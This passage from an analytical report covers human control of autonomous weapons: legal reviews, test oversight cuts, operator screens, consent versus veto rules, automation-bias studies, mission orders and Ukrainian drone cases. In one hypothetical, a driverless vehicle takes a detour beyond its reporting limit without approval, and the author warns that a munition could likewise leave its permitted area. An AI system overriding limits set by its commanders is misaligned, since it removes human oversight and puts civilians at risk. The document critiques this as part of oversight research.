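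Reviewers ask whether any treaty that binds the state bans the weapon outright, as one treaty bans blinding lasers. They also ask whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a particular military objective and limit its effects as the law requires. They judge the weapon by its normal, expected use, not by every possible misuse. They can also attach conditions, such as allowing its use only at sea.

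Much of the legal review of an autonomous weapon depends on test results, because the weapon selects its own targets. A reviewer can assess a rifle mainly by its accuracy and the wounds it causes, since the soldier chooses the target. The engineers of an autonomous weapon also have to explain what triggers an attack, how often the weapon made false matches and in which conditions, how reliably its boundary and self-destruct mechanism work, and what it does if the radio link fails. The reviewer also needs to know where the force plans to use the weapon, because someone who knows only that the truck-hunting software is 94.5% accurate cannot tell that most of its attacks on a busy road would hit civilians.

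A review can also be no better than the tests behind it. The M85 submunition had a 1% failure rate on the test range, and a lawyer who relied on that figure would have thought the weapon much safer than it was in combat. Outsiders can rarely check such judgements, because the protocol does not require states to publish their reviews.

### When a weapon needs a new review

A modified weapon needs a new review if the change could alter the answers to the reviewers' questions. A new battery rarely alters them, but a retrained target profile easily can. Moving the weapon from the sea to a city can do so just as easily, even if its software is unchanged.

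The US Department of Defense requires legal reviews of modifications as well as new weapons. It requires renewed senior approval if the algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved. Lawyers could sensibly use the same test to decide when a modification needs review, but the result would depend on how they interpret "substantially". Ten updates, each too small to need a review, can together change a weapon substantially without any lawyer examining the result. Reviewers could avoid this by comparing each new version with the last one they reviewed, instead of the last one in service.

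The Hamburg research institute GIGA (2026) accepts that legal review before fielding can, in principle, be meaningful for weapons that use *offline learning*, which ends before deployment. It distinguishes this from *online learning*, which continues during operations. Its analysis therefore supports a narrower conclusion than its claim that machine-learning systems make such review meaningless because they change unpredictably in use.

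The criticism is sound for online learning. The Department of Defense guidebook describes a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid everything brown, a change that people might barely notice. A system that keeps learning can also forget its training for rare but important situations. Its test results therefore provide "only a snapshot" of its performance, and a legal review based on them has the same weakness.

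The usual reply is to freeze the software and repeat the review whenever someone changes it, much as the ICRC and the group Article 36 recommend. This answers the objection that the weapon in service is not the one the lawyers approved, since an inspector can compare the two copies of the software. But a frozen profile can still go out of date, for example if civilians start to flee in the enemy's model of truck. The Department of Defense manual therefore requires both monitoring for such shifts in the data and criteria, set in advance, for when to test again. It does not yet cover generative AI or reinforcement learning (in which software learns by trial and error), because the test procedures for them are not mature.

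Freezing the system and reviewing it repeatedly can preserve a meaningful check, but only if the state has enough testers and lawyers to keep up with the updates.

### From test results to limits of use

Test results help to control a weapon only if they reach the people who use it. Suppose testers find that the munition falsely matches 1% of civilian trucks on open farmland but 10% in snow. Developers should record this in the *model card*, a short document on what the software is for, what it can do and where it fails. The operating instructions can then include a limit based on the finding, such as a ban on use over snow near civilian traffic. Trainers can build an exercise around the finding so that operators see the false matches for themselves, and the commander can check the weather before a launch.

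The finding can get lost at any of these steps. If a tenth of the trials took place in snow, the average false-match rate is about 2%, and a commander who sees only the average will expect only a fifth of the errors that occur in snow. Someone who reads "tested in winter" cannot know whether there was snow on the ground. An operator who is given a limit without its reason may also misread it, for example by taking "do not use below 0 °C" for advice about the battery and using the weapon on a mild day before the snow has melted.

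US policy requires commanders to use autonomous weapons in ways consistent with their testing, which they can do only if they know what the tests covered. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that commanders may mistakenly use a system in situations where it does not work, or leave it unused where it would have worked well.

### The Pentagon's operational test office

In the United States, an office called the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) checks whether the armed services test their major weapons realistically. Congress created it in 1983 after scandals over weapons such as the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered large cuts to the office's staff. He said the cuts would save $300 million a year and that redundant work was slowing the delivery of weapons, according to *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent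 Test Office* (Bloomberg Government, 2025).

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the results in *Weapon Systems Testing* (GAO, 2026). It found that the test office had 89 authorised civilian positions in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 the following January. The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. A letter to Hegseth from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross (Office of Senator Warren, 2026) uses a different count from the same audit, a fall from 126 positions to 30, and does not mention the later partial recovery.

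This is an average of about three programmes per position before the cuts and just under four in January 2026, but the average doesn't account for differences in expertise. Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, some in fields where they lacked expertise, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. These staff had a reason to stress the harm, since their office had just lost most of its workforce. But GAO also concluded that the office had become less able to oversee testing, although the changes had streamlined some processes.

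Oversight is weakest for weapons the Pentagon buys through a faster route called the middle tier of acquisition. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 such programmes, as Scanlon reported in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Autonomous weapons must be tested realistically whichever route they take, but on most fast-track programmes the office does not check how well the services have tested them.

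Warren and Norcross said the budget cut in the 2025 plan was almost 80%. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026), the Pentagon's next budget request proposed cutting the office's funds by two-thirds, while a Senate committee wanted to give the office explicit duties for testing autonomous weapons.

By the end of July 2026, the office had also removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website (Terrill, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, 2026). Commanders should still be able to get test results internally, so the loss is greater for outside researchers and for allied governments that want an independent account of a weapon before they buy it.

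Staff also lost access to test data for about two months when a support contract stopped, and GAO suggested considering whether the Pentagon needs its own repository. The December 2026 text of the annual defence bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), has sections on a test data repository and on the availability of the office's annual reports.

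## What operators are shown and what they can do

A person who supervises an autonomous weapon from a console sees only what the screen shows and can do only what the controls allow, so the people who design the interface decide whether supervision is possible. If a munition is about to dive at a bus, the operator can prevent the attack only if the bus appears on the screen in time and a button can still call the munition off. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) distinguishes control by design from "finger on the button" control, in which a person stops an engagement as a last resort. It notes that earlier design may determine what the button can do.

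### What the screen has to show

*Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022) gives three basic requirements for controlling an autonomous system: operators must be able to observe its status, predict its behaviour and influence it. The first two require the screen for a loitering munition to show at least four things.

- *Its mode.* The munition may be searching, waiting for approval or free to attack. An operator who wrongly believes that it is waiting for approval will think that doing nothing is safe.
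- *Why it classed an object as a target.* If the screen shows that the match rests mainly on engine heat, the operator knows that a bus could match too.
- *How uncertain the match is.* If testers found more false matches in snow, a match in snow should look different on the screen.
- *What happens next.* The operator needs to know which object the munition will attack, when, and until what moment anyone can still stop it.

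The display should give the operator what psychologists call *situation awareness*, which means perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. A red box around a vehicle helps the operator perceive it, but does little to help with understanding or prediction.

In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Puscas blames too much trust in the ship's Aegis combat system and a needlessly complex display, which made the crew think the airliner was descending towards them. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) uses the same case as an example of too little trust, saying that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. In both accounts, the ship's sensors had better information than the crew acted on.

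A simpler screen is not always better. Many specialists whom Puscas cites or interviewed think that a simple display only hides complexity from the operator. That does no harm if the operator does not need what is hidden. For example, studies of reconnaissance drones found that operators wanted to point the camera, not control the aircraft's roll and pitch, so designers looked for interfaces that did not require them to fly the aircraft. But hiding the reason for a match can do harm, because the operator needs it to notice a mistake.

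### What the controls have to allow

Five controls matter most, and each can exist on the console without being much use:

| Control | What it does | What can make it useless |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Lets the munition attack the target on the screen | A bus has stopped beside the target since the picture was taken |
| Refuse | Makes the munition leave that target alone | The munition matches the same vehicle again a minute later |
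| Pause | Keeps the munition circling without attacking | The battery is nearly empty |
| Abort | Breaks off an attack that has begun | The munition is too close to turn away |
| Take over | Lets a person steer | The radio link is jammed, or the operator has not been following events |

US policy requires clear procedures for activating and deactivating a weapon's functions, but a clear procedure can still be too slow. If approving an attack takes one press and refusing it requires going through three menus, a hurried operator will approve more attacks.

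Taking over is probably the hardest of the five. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) compares it with a self-driving car that suddenly hands control to its passenger in difficult motorway traffic. The passenger has neither the time nor the awareness to do better than the car, but will probably get the blame for the crash. An operator who has to take over a diving munition three seconds before impact is in the same position.

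### Scales of automation

Engineers have long tried to rank the ways of dividing work between people and computers. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea vehicles, which researchers later applied to many other machines. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, adapts this kind of research into five levels for weapons and judges which of them are acceptable. Sharkey chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns against autonomous weapons. The two scales line up roughly as follows:

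| Sheridan and Verplank | What the computer does | Sharkey's nearest level | His verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person does it all | 1: a person deliberates about the target before any attack | Ideal |
| 2–3 | Offers all the options, or a few | 2: a person chooses from suggested targets | Acceptable if there is time to deliberate |
| 4–5 | Suggests one option and, at level 5, carries it out if the person approves | 3: a person approves the computer's target | Unacceptable |
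| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes it in a limited time | 4: a person has a short time to veto | Unacceptable |
| 7–10 | Acts by itself, and may or may not inform the person afterwards | 5: the weapon selects and attacks alone | Unacceptable |

Besides a lack of automation, Sharkey's first level requires that the commander or operator be fully aware of the target area at the time of the attack, have time to think, and be able to stop the attack quickly. His fifth level merges four levels of the older scale that differ in what people learn afterwards. That difference can matter because an operator who hears at once that a munition has hit a civilian truck can still stop the next attack.

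Sharkey rejects his third level, at which a person approves every attack, because of automation bias. He cites an experiment by the engineer Mary Cummings on an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. People who worked at this level became significantly less accurate when the computer's recommendation was wrong. His rejection is surprising because a person's approval would seem to provide the positive human action that Article 36 asks for to initiate an attack.

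That experiment is good evidence that approval can be a weak check, but does not show that choosing from a list is always a stronger one. An operator with five minutes and live video may examine a single suggestion more carefully than an operator with twenty seconds would examine a list of ten. Sharkey warns that people tend to accept the top target on a ranked list unless they have enough time and attention to deliberate. The time available and the quality of the information may matter more than the level of control.

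In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed rating automation separately for four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They separated them because a system can be highly automated in one function and not in another. Suppose software examines 500 trucks, shows the operator five, and takes no action until the operator approves. The operator has close control over carrying out the action, but the software has already narrowed the choice to those five trucks. If it missed an ambulance's markings, the operator may see only an enemy truck.

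### What happens if nobody answers

A weapon that needs consent does not attack until an operator approves, while one that works by veto attacks unless the operator refuses in time. Both give the same result if the operator answers every request promptly, but if the operator doesn't respond, only the weapon that works by veto attacks.

Suppose a system sends 100 requests, 90 about enemy vehicles and 10 about civilian ones. The operator answers 80% of each group in time and gets nine in ten of those answers right. On average:

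| Rule | Enemy vehicles attacked | Civilian vehicles attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | 65 | 0.8 |
| Veto | 83 | 2.8 |

The operator is equally skilled in both cases, and all the extra attacks come from the 20 unanswered requests. These invented numbers probably understate the harm from the veto system, because people tend to take longer over doubtful cases. If the operator answers only half of the requests about civilian vehicles in time, the veto system attacks 5.5 of those vehicles and the consent system attacks 0.5.

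In Trabucco's hypothetical case for the Modern War Institute, a drone displayed what looked like a request for the operator's consent, but its programmers had set it to treat silence as permission. It fired while the operator was still deliberating, perhaps because of doubt about who was in the targeted vehicle. Sharkey objects that giving operators only a veto undermines the legal presumptions that protect civilians in cases of doubt.

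The drone's designers could just as easily have programmed it to let the vehicle go, or to keep following it into the residential area and prompt the operator again if it came out. The rule for what the drone does if the operator doesn't respond is a clear example of the control that developers and planners have. The operator cannot change that rule in the last three seconds, and may not know it.

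In the example, requiring consent lets 18 enemy vehicles escape. If the enemy jams the radio link, every request goes unanswered and the weapon never attacks. A veto is much easier to justify for a ship under missile attack than on a road, because waiting for an answer could mean losing the ship. One weapon could use different rules for different targets, provided that the screen always shows which rule applies.

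For now, some military designers still require human consent. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), written for Brazil's armed forces, describes software that divides a request among several AI agents. A person must approve any recommendation that could affect weapons before it takes effect. How much protection this gives depends on whether the people approving the recommendations actually check them.

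### Experiments with human-machine teams

There is little direct evidence from weapons, but researchers have tested similar ways of dividing decisions elsewhere. In an early study, van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues asked seven health professionals to sort patients in a simulated pandemic with too few hospital beds (*Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, 2021). At first, software only advised them. Next, it decided routine cases itself and passed the difficult ones to the professional, who could change this division. Finally, it decided every case while the professional watched and could not overrule it.

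When the software gave them advice, participants said they felt adequately in control, yet many changed their decision when it disagreed with them. One explained that "all those other doctors probably know best", but the advice came from the choices of ten people with no medical expertise. Questionnaires and interviews often measure whether people feel in control, which is therefore poor evidence that they are.

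When the software shared the decisions, most participants found it hard to keep track, partly because it could fill beds they needed for their own patients. All the participants were uncomfortable when they could not overrule it. They made little use of its explanations, and one complained that reading one explanation meant missing the decisions about three other patients. The study had only seven participants, who all tried the designs in the same order, so it can reveal problems but not measure how common they are.

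van Diggelen and colleagues later put eight soldiers on a treadmill in virtual reality, where they searched for victims of an explosion with an unarmed robot dog. The soldiers felt less in control when the robot was out of sight and they did not know what it was doing. Several also said that control should not add to their workload by making them approve many of the robot's actions. The researchers did not measure performance, but they took the complaint seriously and suggested making more decisions in advance. For example, someone could forbid a surveillance drone to fly low over civilians before it takes off. This saves the operator's attention for cases that nobody foresaw.

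*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), a larger study by a different team, examined how advice affects moral judgements. In the study, 62 US military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser, then chose among five ways of trading soldiers' lives against civilians' lives. The adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which in this scenario meant sacrificing civilians, and 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answer. The share who changed was almost the same with the robot (20 of 41) as with the human (10 of 21). When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed their answer again.

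The study had no control group that answered the question repeatedly without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds simply because the researchers kept asking. Even so, showing an operator only one side of a decision would be unwise. Tossell and colleagues recommend presenting the competing considerations together. For example, a targeting screen could show the value of the enemy truck and the number of people nearby in the same view, instead of leaving the number of people for a second page.

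### Why explanations may not catch mistakes

Showing operators the reasons for a recommendation may help them reject wrong advice. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) tested this in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* with 131 students, who each chose between two uncrewed vehicles in 200 missions. Software recommended the right vehicle 75% of the time. In half of the missions, the screen also showed how the software had scored each vehicle, with a graph of the factors it had taken into account, such as rain. A careful participant could then spot the software's mistakes, because any factor it had overlooked was missing from the graph.

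| | Basic display | Fuller explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice that students accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice that students rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Correct decisions overall | 82.5% | 86.5% |

(The last row follows from the other two, since a quarter of the advice was wrong.) The explanation made the students faster and more accurate, and they found the work easier. But nearly all the improvement in accuracy came from the students accepting good advice more often. If the software had been recommending targets, the explanation would have helped the students approve more of the right attacks but would have done little to help them prevent the wrong ones.

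In two experiments with 73 and 88 students, *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) found that letting people decide when to open the fuller explanation made their decisions no more accurate than a fixed display did. The students opened it on 41% of missions. In the first experiment, mistakes on some missions carried a larger financial penalty, but the students opened the explanation about equally often on these (40%) and on the others (37%). The researchers also pooled six experiments with the same task and found that fuller explanations made people accept more right advice and agree with the software more in general, but did not make them better at rejecting wrong advice.

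This is not true of every experiment. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a 2022 review, describes studies in which people became better at both. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, a 2023 experiment, had mixed results. Tatasciore and colleagues report that fuller explanations in that experiment made no overall difference to how well people rejected wrong advice, but did help them reject it when it came from the less reliable version of the software. A plausible reason is that people check an explanation for errors when they expect to find some. If so, explanations may help least with a weapon whose advice is nearly always right.

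According to *Adjust for Trust* (2025), earlier studies found that people tend to believe plausible written explanations without examining their accuracy or logic. The Brazilian proposal calls for a justification that the user can trace back to the data. An operator who reads "military vehicle, moving with a convoy" learns little that could expose a mistake. The drone picture behind that description may show a bus, but the operator has to open the picture to see it.

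Explaining the software before work begins avoids some of the time pressure. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, told 72 students which factors a collision-avoidance aid's advice was based on before they used the aid to steer a simulated ship. The students followed the advice more often and steered more safely than participants in an earlier experiment. These differences can't be attributed to the explanation alone, because the researchers had also changed the aid to account for the traffic rules at sea.

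Most of these participants were students with an hour or two of practice, and soldiers may do better. Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, a target-identification task with advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. The cadets' reliance on the algorithm was better calibrated than that of 702 members of the public who had done the same task. However, the cadets were volunteers taking a short survey, which is very different from supervising a weapon in combat.

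### Showing probabilities

Trabucco suggests that an operator might respond differently to "95% probability that the target is an enemy" than to "5% probability that it is not". The two statements are mathematically the same, but "5%" draws attention to the people a mistake would kill. She presents this as a possibility, not an experimental result. A designer could show both, and add that about two of every 40 such targets a unit approves will not be enemies.

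Careful wording does not help if the screen shows the operator the wrong number. In the earlier example of the busy road, the software classified 98.9% of all trucks correctly, but only 47% of its matches were enemy trucks. Displaying "99% accurate" next to a match would be truthful but badly misleading. The operator needs the 47% figure, which the software can calculate only with a reasonable estimate of how many civilian trucks are on the road.

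The operator also needs to know how readily the software raises an alarm. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021) explains that designers set software for recognising underwater mines to flag too many objects so that it misses fewer mines. This is sensible if someone will check each flagged object. But if the software is connected to a weapon that attacks unless the operator vetoes it, any false alarm the operator doesn't veto in time leads to an attack.

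Even accurate statements of confidence may not reduce mistakes. In the 2024 experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, about half of the students also saw the software's advice labelled "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The researchers had told them that the labels meant 90% and 60% confidence, and the software was right that often. The students rejected 74% of the wrong advice with the lower label but only 64% with the higher one. Over 100 missions, they accepted about 7 of the 25 wrong recommendations, roughly as many as the students who saw no labels. In a second ship experiment, Pharmer and colleagues also found no benefit from displaying confidence estimates beside the advice.

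The students reasonably trusted the "highly confident" advice more, since it was right more often. But this made them less likely to notice when that advice was wrong, as it might be about a model of bus that fits the target profile almost perfectly.

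## Commanders' decisions before an attack

An operator can approve, refuse or abort only the attacks that a commander's order allows. The commander decides whether to use an autonomous weapon, what it may attack, where and for how long, who supervises it, and what it does if the radio link fails. If the enemy jams the link, people may be unable to make any further decisions about the attack.

### How a mission order takes shape

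Most major armed forces divide decisions before an attack among three levels of command. Strategic commanders turn a political aim into military objectives, operational commanders turn the objectives into tasks, and tactical commanders assign units and weapons to the tasks. *The human element in decisions about the use of force* (2020) depicts these decisions as an iceberg, with the use of the weapon as the visible tip. The full process for choosing targets is called *deliberate targeting*, and the shorter process for targets that appear during an operation is called *dynamic targeting*. States must make legal advisers available to commanders "when necessary", but this does not mean that a lawyer examines every strike.

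The tactical commander first has to decide whether the weapon suits the task. Miller, a US Army lawyer, imagines an autonomous anti-tank weapon that mistakes civilian vehicles for tanks slightly more often than a person would. The commander needs to know that error rate and the conditions in which it gets worse. As Trabucco points out in Just Security, commanders do not need to be able to write code to know this, just as they do not need to know the physics of bullets. The commander also has to compare the weapon with the alternatives, because when several options offer the same military advantage, the law requires choosing the one with the least risk to civilians. In Miller's example, the commander keeps the attack helicopters for the towns, where pilots can better tell fighters from civilians, and sends the autonomous weapon to the roads outside.

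The commander next sets limits on the weapon's use. Miller considers area and time the minimum that a commander must be able to control. The commander might restrict the anti-tank weapon to stretches of road far from towns and to hours with little traffic, while soldiers put up roadblocks to keep civilians out. Closer to a town, the commander might add no-fire areas. The US military already records these in digital systems, which the weapon could use if it were designed to do so.

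The order must also comply with the *rules of engagement*, a military's own instructions on when its members may use force. These can be stricter than the law and can require a more senior commander to approve risky attacks. Some rules, such as a ban on attacks west of a river, are easy to turn into settings. A rule that soldiers may fire only at people who show hostile intent is harder, because somebody has to judge behaviour, and a target profile for tanks cannot do that. A commander under such a rule must either have a person approve each attack or choose another weapon.

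Staff then estimate how many civilians the attack might harm. For a bomb aimed at one building, they can study that building and those around it. For a weapon that selects its own targets, the estimate has to cover everything the weapon might hit throughout the area and period in which it operates.

### One munition, two orders

Suppose a commander has loitering munitions that can recognise enemy missile boats and truck-mounted rocket launchers. One order sends four of them over the open sea and another sends one to farmland near a town:

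| Term of the order | Open sea | Near the town |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted target | Missile boats | Rocket launchers on trucks |
| Area | 400 square kilometres, away from shipping lanes | 4 square kilometres of farmland |
| Period | Two hours, day or night | 20 minutes, at night |
| Protected places | A hospital ship's route | The town, a clinic and two farms |
| Munitions | Four, each with its own quarter of the area | One |
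| Supervision | An operator watches and can abort | An operator approves each attack |
| If the link fails | Keep searching, then ditch in the sea | Attack nothing and self-destruct over an empty field |
| Approval of the order | The ship's captain | The brigade commander, after legal advice |
| Reason to recall | Fishing boats gather in the area | Traffic gets past the roadblock |

The staff expect two fishing boats in the sea area, each with a crew of four. If the munitions mistake 1% of such boats for missile boats, and a hit kills everyone on board, mistaken attacks will cause 2 × 0.01 × 4 = 0.08 deaths on average.

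Using the same terms on land would be reckless. If each square kilometre has five civilian trucks by day, 400 square kilometres contain 2,000, and a 1% error rate produces 20 false matches. With two real launchers in the area, ten out of every eleven matches would be wrong. The second order reduces the area to 4 square kilometres and delays the attack until night, when only two trucks are there and another two drive in during the 20 minutes. If each truck carries two people, mistaken attacks will cause 4 × 0.01 × 2 = 0.08 deaths on average, the same as at sea, even without an operator to catch the errors.

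The town order still needs stricter supervision than the sea order, because an attack on a correctly identified target can also kill civilians. At sea, nobody is likely to be near a missile boat except its crew. If there is a 10% chance that one farm worker is close enough to a launcher to die in the explosion, hitting the launcher adds 0.1 expected deaths, more than all the mistaken attacks combined. Better recognition of launchers would not reduce this risk, but an operator who sees the farm worker on the screen can delay the attack.

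Instructions for what a weapon should do if it loses its communications link differ for the same reason. Under Miller's test, the weapon may continue attacking only if the commander could lawfully use it without supervision in those circumstances. Otherwise, it has to stop. If a weapon can neither resist jamming nor follow such an instruction, he advises commanders to plan as if nobody were supervising it. The brigade commander in the example could not then send it near the town.

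An order can also become unsafe without anyone changing the limits in it. Suppose the launch near the town is delayed from two in the morning to seven. Now 20 trucks are in the area and another ten drive in, so expected deaths from mistaken matches rise from 0.08 to 0.6 if no operator intervenes. The planner who estimated the traffic may have gone off duty, and the crew that launches the munition may never have seen the estimate.

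### Control spread over the targeting process

Merel Ekelhof, a researcher who spoke with more than 50 targeting practitioners, thinks it is a mistake to look for human control only in the person who fires. She argued this in *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on an ICRC blog, and in the journal article *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019).

In her example, which involves no autonomous weapon, an F-16 pilot has to bomb a military compound with satellite-guided bombs on a cloudy night in heavy rain. Before take-off the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, the points to hit, the recommended weapons, an estimate of civilian harm and the weather forecast. Intelligence staff, lawyers and a commander have already approved the target. The pilot loads the coordinates, flies to within range and presses the release switch when the computer suggests it. Because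 the risk to civilians is low, the pilot may not need to ask for final permission. The pilot never sees the compound, gathers intelligence about it or analyses the law.

This routine mission might lack meaningful human control if that control had to come from the pilot. Ekelhof concludes that control is distributed among the people who set objectives, approve targets, estimate harm and choose weapons. She thinks it is better to ask whether the military organisation as a whole controls the critical decisions. She warns that new rules based on a misunderstanding of how armed forces work could weaken the existing law.

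This is convincing as a description, although some supporters of meaningful human control say they never disagreed. One, writing for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, argues that the concept always included the "systems, processes, and doctrines" around an attack. The Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* likewise describes an effort to extend the concept from the operator's authorisation to the weapon's design.

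It is harder to say whether distributed control is good control, because the signatures on a target file don't show whether each reviewer checked it independently. Suppose three people sign each file, and each would miss 20% of the errors when checking it. If they work independently, only 0.8% of errors get past all three. If the second and third just confirm that the first has signed, 20% do.

Something close to the second case happened in May 1999, when an American bomber dropped satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The bomber was meant to hit a Yugoslav military supply office nearby. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that analysts had located the office by a flawed method, that none of the databases used to check targets had the embassy in the right place, and that nobody in the review process noticed either mistake. Adding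 reviewers would probably not have helped if they had relied on the same databases.

The law limits how far people can rely on each other. According to Miller, commanders must seek out information that is reasonably available and may not trust an assurance they should have known was unreliable. These duties help when a commander can check the information, but a pilot flying above the clouds mostly can't, so the earlier checks have to be sound.

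Another important difference between Ekelhof's example and an autonomous attack is that her pilot, who doesn't see the compound, can rely on somebody else having examined it. Nobody has examined the particular truck that an autonomous munition will hit, and spreading control over more planners would not change that. Ekelhof doesn't claim that every distributed process is good enough, and she accepts that meaningful human control could still help to set the threshold.

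### What people still choose in Ukraine

Both sides in Ukraine use *terminal guidance*, "last mile" software that keeps a drone on target when jamming cuts its link to the operator. In June 2026, the Norwegian journalist Valle (2026) reported in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* that people still flew the drones manually towards the target, while neural networks recognised objects and steered the final stretch. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, similarly reports that until August the two armies had used machine vision on a large scale only to lock on to a target that an operator had already chosen.

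In 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026), an analyst from Ukraine's 413th unmanned systems regiment said Ukrainian drones can finish a mission after being jammed. If an operator chose the target before the link failed, that choice is the last human decision. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour that locked on from 500 metres away would hit 18 seconds later, leaving little time for the scene to change.

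Soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade said in March 2026 that they were using the Bumblebee, a drone from Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat. According to *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, the drone's software can use a stored database to distinguish a target, lock on and guide the drone to impact, with or without a pilot. "Without a pilot" leaves open whether a person still chooses the target, and therefore whether the Bumblebee is an autonomous weapon. Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov told the New York Times that the country is also testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently.

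Russia seems to have used such a system against the city of Zaporizhzhia, where a Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station on 6 July 2026 and killed three people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that operators had sent the drone to that particular petrol station, where its software was to choose the final target. Developers had reportedly trained the software to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a building and exploded before it reached the tanks.

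The evidence that the drone flew without an operator is fairly specific, but it comes from Ukrainian officials and experts who examined the wreckage, and so from one side of the war. They found no antennas for contacting an operator, and none of the roughly six drones in the group was transmitting. An unencrypted Nvidia minicomputer held terrain images for navigation and code listing the kinds of object to attack. Meduza notes that the reporters photographed the computers in two other drones from these attacks, and that their article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

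If this account is right, the last human decision was the choice of a petrol station as the target, and perhaps the time of the attack. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone takes 18 minutes to fly 30 kilometres, long enough for everyone at a petrol station to leave and other customers to arrive. The drone failed at steering, so better target recognition would not have made this attack safe. Even a direct hit on propane tanks could have killed people. The planners could have prevented the deaths by choosing a target away from civilians.

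### Command in place of control

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, propose to give up "meaningful human control" as the standard for military robots. They base their alternative on *mission command*, the practice in many Western armies of telling subordinates what to achieve, why, and within what limits, but letting them decide how as events change. Hepworth and colleagues want machines to work the same way, partly because an enemy can jam any weapon that needs constant supervision, and partly because waiting for a person wastes the machine's speed.

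In one invented example, a driverless vehicle carries a wounded soldier to hospital. It offers the commander three routes, and the commander picks the one with a moderate risk of detection. The commander tells it to put concealment before speed and to report any detour that would add more than 5% to the journey time, along with a recommendation. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7%. The vehicle sends a message, but it is out of radio contact, so it takes the detour anyway. The commander hears about it partway through and approves.

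Hepworth and colleagues treat this as a success, and for an ambulance it probably is. But the commander had told the vehicle to report a long detour without saying whether to wait for an answer, and the software gave the mission's purpose priority over the limit. A munition that applied the same priority might follow a rocket launcher out of its assigned 4 square kilometres of farmland and into the town, because its mission is to destroy launchers. This would be most likely when the link was down and nobody could stop the munition.

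The proposal has advantages. It focuses on decisions that people can still make when jamming is certain, and it requires them to state the purpose, limits and acceptable risk before launch. Officers already know how to write such orders. The proposal also applies to ambulances and supply vehicles, which a standard for attacks does not cover.

Some of the advantage of "command" over meaningful human control comes from defining control narrowly, as direct oversight by an operator who can intervene. Supporters of meaningful human control who include doctrine and planning in the concept would not accept that definition. Replacing "control" with "command" could also lose the focus on individual attacks. *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, by Amoroso and Tamburrini, recalls that Article 36 wanted control over *individual attacks* to become a legal requirement.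 A commander could give a clear intent for a whole day's operation and remain in command throughout without making a judgement about any single attack.

The comparison with human subordinates has limits too. Mission command depends on mutual trust, which Hepworth and colleagues accept is impossible with a machine. They think the commander's confidence in a tested system can be enough. But a lieutenant who exceeds an order understands what the army is trying to achieve, can recognise that an attack has become unlawful and may face a court martial. Tests justify confidence only in situations similar to those tested, but initiative matters most in situations nobody expected.

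*Meaningful human command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes an earlier version of the idea that leaves less for the machine to decide. It is based on advance care directives, in which patients decide what doctors should do if they can no longer choose for themselves. A military "advance control directive" would record what an autonomous system may do in situations too fast, or too slow and dull, for people to follow as they happen. Commanders would prepare it with experts and rehearse in simulations that slow down a missile defence or speed up a long submarine patrol so that a person can judge each decision. Devitt does not specify which legal limits a directive must contain.

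A commander could combine the two approaches by letting the munition trade speed, height and route against each other, while setting limits it may never break on the area, the permitted targets and the protected places. The munition could then take a longer route around a storm without further approval, but it would have to stop pursuing the launcher at the edge of the farmland.

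## Supervision while the weapon is operating

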